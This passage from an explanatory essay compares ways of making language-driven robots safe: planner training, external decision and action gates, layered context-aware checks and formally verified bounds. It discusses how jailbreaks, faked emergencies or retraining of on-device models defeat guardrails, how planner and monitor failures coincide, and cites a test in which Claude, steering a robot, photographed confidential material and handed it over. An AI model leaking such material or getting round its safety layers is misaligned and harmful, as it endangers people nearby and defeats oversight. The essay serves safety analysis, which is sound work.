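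*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) measures how similar models' mistakes are, correcting for the agreement expected from their accuracy alone. More capable models made more similar mistakes, and question difficulty explained little of this trend. If the trend continues, replacing both the planner and the guardrail with better models would make each fail less often, but a larger share of their failures would coincide.

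These studies used forecasting questions and general benchmarks, so they don't measure how often a planner and its guardrail miss the same danger in a kitchen. Whether two layers fail together also depends on their inputs. RoboGuard ran its planner and its rule writer on the same model and still stopped most attacks, because the rule writer never received the attacker's words. Two layers that run on different models but receive the same jailbroken request, or the same camera image of a misleading sign, might do worse.

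A motion filter covers only a small share of harms, but it can still work when the planner fails. A film script that changes what a planner agrees to doesn't change the measured distance to a person. Dung and Mai argue that research should often favour a technique that fails in different cases from the others over one that fails less often but in the same cases. They compared methods for training AI models, in an analysis they describe as exploratory, but the argument also applies to robots.

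### Four views on where safety belongs

Some researchers want safety *trained into the planning model*. One argument is that most harms within limits depend on information only the planner has, such as what the person asked for and what happened earlier. The planner can also drop one task to help somebody in danger, which a motion filter can't do. The illustration also supports this view, because halving the share of harmful requests that the planner accepts halves the total harm, whatever its kind.

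Training, however, gives no guarantee for a particular case. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati, 2026) notes that training examples cover only a sparse sample of an effectively unlimited range of situations, so the assurance is statistical. The caution a model learns in chat also may not carry over to a robot. *The Case for Physical AI Safety* (2026), from the nonprofit Physical AI Safety Institute, cites a test in which Claude, while steering a robot, photographed confidential material on request and handed it over. The institute raises money for research on this problem, so it has a reason to stress the gap, but Sun's team found the same pattern in its robot-arm trials.

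Chatbot companies keep their models on their own servers, but robot makers have strong reasons to run models on the robot itself, to avoid delays and lost connections. An owner or thief with access to the model's files could retrain it until it stopped refusing harmful commands.

In a position paper at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, Kim and colleagues argue for *external modular layers*. Their design has two gates. A *decision gate* screens each plan and can reject it or ask the user what they meant. An *action gate* checks every motion command just before it reaches the motors, and nothing upstream can bypass it. Because the gates are separate, one can fail without disabling the other, and engineers can test or replace either one without retraining the planner.

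In one example, a robot is carrying a hot pan to the counter when a child walks into its path. A decision gate working alone might apply a rule about hot objects near children, reject the plan and leave the robot frozen with the pan in the air. In one proposed design, the monitoring software sets a keep-out zone around the child, which grows from 0.3 m to 1 m because the pan is hot, and the action gate enforces it. The robot slows down, takes another route and puts the pan farther away.

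The example shows how a judgement about meaning could make a motion limit more useful, but it is a thought experiment, and it works only if the monitoring software recognises the pan as hot. Kim and colleagues concede that a guardrail built on a large model may share training data and design choices with the planner it checks, and they call for ways to measure that overlap.

In their 2026 *Science Robotics* paper, Robey and colleagues argue for layered, context-aware safety. According to the GRASP Lab account, they propose written principles in the planner's standing instructions, safety checks at several stages of the system, and training data that teaches which actions are safe in which circumstances. Robey says that shutting down at predefined limits was often enough in the past because engineers could anticipate most risks. The strength of this view is that it starts from the harms that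 fixed limits miss. *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots*, by several of the same researchers, gives the example of a hallway where a robot should drive differently depending on whether the hallway is crowded or empty and whether there is an emergency.

But the three proposals aren't independent layers. Written principles and safety training both act on the planner, so a jailbreak that gets the planner to ignore one may well get it to ignore the other. Only the checks at other stages could then catch an unsafe plan, and how independent those checks are depends on how engineers build them.

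The most demanding position is *verified bounds on the whole system*. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) argues that an AI system should come with a quantitative safety guarantee made from three parts: a model of how its actions affect the world, a mathematical specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification according to the model. Tests alone can't provide this guarantee, the paper argues, because someone may later find an input that the testers missed. For example, OpenAI had ChatGPT evaluated for months, but users got around its precautions within a day of its release. The paper draws a comparison with bridge building, where about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but the rate fell below 0.4% per decade after engineers gained a deeper theoretical understanding.

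Dalrymple and colleagues argue that a model can include its own uncertainty, so a kitchen with people in it need not be too complicated to model. For example, the model can allow a person to do anything within a set of possible behaviours instead of predicting one. They add that every safety strategy relies on assumptions about the world, and that a model at least makes them explicit.

Stating the uncertainty can also show how weak a guarantee is. If the model's chance of being wrong at each step is at most *ε*, they note, a system proven safe for *n* steps stays safe with a probability of at least (1 − *ε*)ⁿ. For a robot that makes ten decisions a second, using a model with at most a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong at each step, the guaranteed probability is 96.5% over one hour and 42% over 24 hours. The true probability could be far higher than the proof guarantees, because a wrong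 model doesn't always lead to harm.

Writing the specification is the harder problem. Dalrymple and colleagues consider it routine to specify that a controller must avoid collisions or stay in a safe region. "Harm" is much harder to specify, because it depends on many facts about the situation and people disagree about borderline cases. They rank specifications on a scale from none at all to a complete encoding of what humans want. An ordinary distance limit is in the middle, since it is a hand-written rule for a narrow property. A rule about hot pans and children would probably need the next level up, where the rule is written in logic but neural networks decide what counts as "hot" or "child". As with RoboGuard, a proof would then cover only the written rule.

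### Where the four views conflict

None of these researchers proposes removing the limits on motion. Their views conflict over what happens when the layers disagree.

Suppose there is a fire, and the robot can fetch an extinguisher only by passing 20 cm from someone in a narrow hallway. A fixed separation limit of 0.5 m would stop it. A fully context-aware layer could recognise the emergency and let the robot through, but a jailbreak that faked an emergency could then do the same. In Kim's hot-pan example, context can only tighten a limit. This rule prevents a faked emergency from loosening the limit, but it sometimes stops the robot from helping when it should. The GRASP Lab account doesn't settle whether context should also be able to loosen a limit, and for a robot with an untrusted planner this matters more than the number of layers.

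Researchers also differ over how much evidence should be required before a robot is put among people. Dalrymple and colleagues think that developers of dangerous systems should have to supply a guarantee, backed by proof or well-supported bounds. Ramnauth and colleagues doubt that this is possible for behaviour that depends on social norms, and describe a trade-off between how broadly a guardrail applies and how strongly it is enforced. Their own system, used in small talk, autism therapy at home and school de-escalation, gives no absolute formal guarantee.

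The results for robots fit that trade-off so far. The proofs cover distance, speed and position, where the limits are easy to state. For hazards such as a knife in a toy box or bleach in a beaker, the only evidence is success rates from tests, and nobody has yet shown that those rates hold against an attacker who studies the system. Requiring proof for the whole system would currently keep most language-driven robots out of homes. Whether that is a flaw in the requirement or its purpose depends on how serious one expects the remaining harms to be.

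### A filter that hides a faulty planner

Low-level layers can hide the faults they correct. If a planner keeps steering at people and the filter keeps braking, the owner sees only a slightly hesitant robot. The fault becomes dangerous if somebody switches off the filter, or if the planner starts making mistakes the filter doesn't cover.

Training under a filter can make this worse. Suppose a robot learns by trial and error and receives a reward for reaching its destination. If the filter always brakes in time, the robot loses little reward by driving straight at a wall, so it has little reason to learn to slow down. Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, trained 880 agents with four kinds of filter or none. They also varied how they assigned penalties and whether the agent received the corrected action,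 and repeated each combination with ten random seeds. They then tested the trained agents with and without the filter, and concluded that training under a filter always carries a risk that the agent becomes dependent on it.

Operators can answer this objection by recording the filter's interventions and treating a sudden rise as an alarm, whereas without a filter the first evidence of a worse planner might be an injury. Suppose a filter normally steps in an average of twice a day. If interventions happen at random, eight or more would occur in a day only about once in 900 days, so a jump to eight after an update is strong evidence that the new planner is worse.

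The alarm would also reveal a common-cause failure. In the illustration, the filter steps in about 10 times per 1,000 harmful requests when the language layers work and 424 times when one attack defeats both. But the filter does not detect a hazard such as a knife the planner has left in a toy box. Even when the language layers work, 13 harms would get through without an alarm for every 10 that set one off, and an attacker who stayed within the filter's limits would set off none.

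Kim and colleagues want planners to learn from the gates' rejections so that they stop proposing actions the gates will block. This would make robots less hesitant, and a planner that learned to keep its distance would be safer even without the filter. However, the planner would learn only about harms the gates recognise. Interventions would become rarer while harms within the gates' limits stayed as common as before, so anyone who judged the planner by the number of interventions would overestimate the improvement. Developers could guard against this by testing the planner in simulation, with the filter off, on scenes kept out of training.

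### A certificate that invites riskier uses

The other objection is that certification may change where people use robots. A hospital or nursery might refuse a robot with no certified safety functions but accept one that has them. If the certificate covers only speed, force and stopping, the robot may end up working around medicines, hot drinks and small children, where the serious harms are the ones the certificate doesn't cover.

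In the illustration, the filter lowers the rate of harm from 2.3% to 1.32% of harmful requests, but higher robot sales could cancel this benefit. If the filter leads companies to sell more robots, and each robot receives as many harmful requests as before, the total number of harms returns to its original level once sales have risen by 74%. If the new robots go to places where each harm is worse, a smaller rise in sales would bring the total damage back to its original level.

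People may also take more risks around a machine they consider safe. Dalrymple and colleagues raise the possibility that human drivers will become more aggressive around self-driving cars as they get used to them, in which case a safety record from the early years would no longer apply. Similarly, a parent who has watched a robot stop for a toddler a hundred times might leave the two alone together. The stops are good evidence that the robot won't run into the child, but not that it won't hand the child something dangerous.

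The objection depends on certification leading to deployments that wouldn't otherwise happen. The Physical AI Safety Institute expects very strong economic incentives to put robots into wide use, and Unitree already sells robot dogs whose obstacle avoidance an ordinary command can switch off. Where companies would sell the robots anyway, adding a lower layer that works has almost no downside. The objection is stronger for hospitals, nurseries and care homes, where buyers are more likely to insist on certification and less able to check what the certificate doesn't cover.

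A narrower certificate would answer part of the objection. It could specify which objects the robot may handle, whether children may be present, and how rarely the stop function fails. A buyer could easily mistake that failure rate for the chance that the robot hurts somebody. But a restriction on objects is useful only if something enforces it. If the planner decides what the robot picks up, the restriction is only an instruction, which a jailbreak can override.
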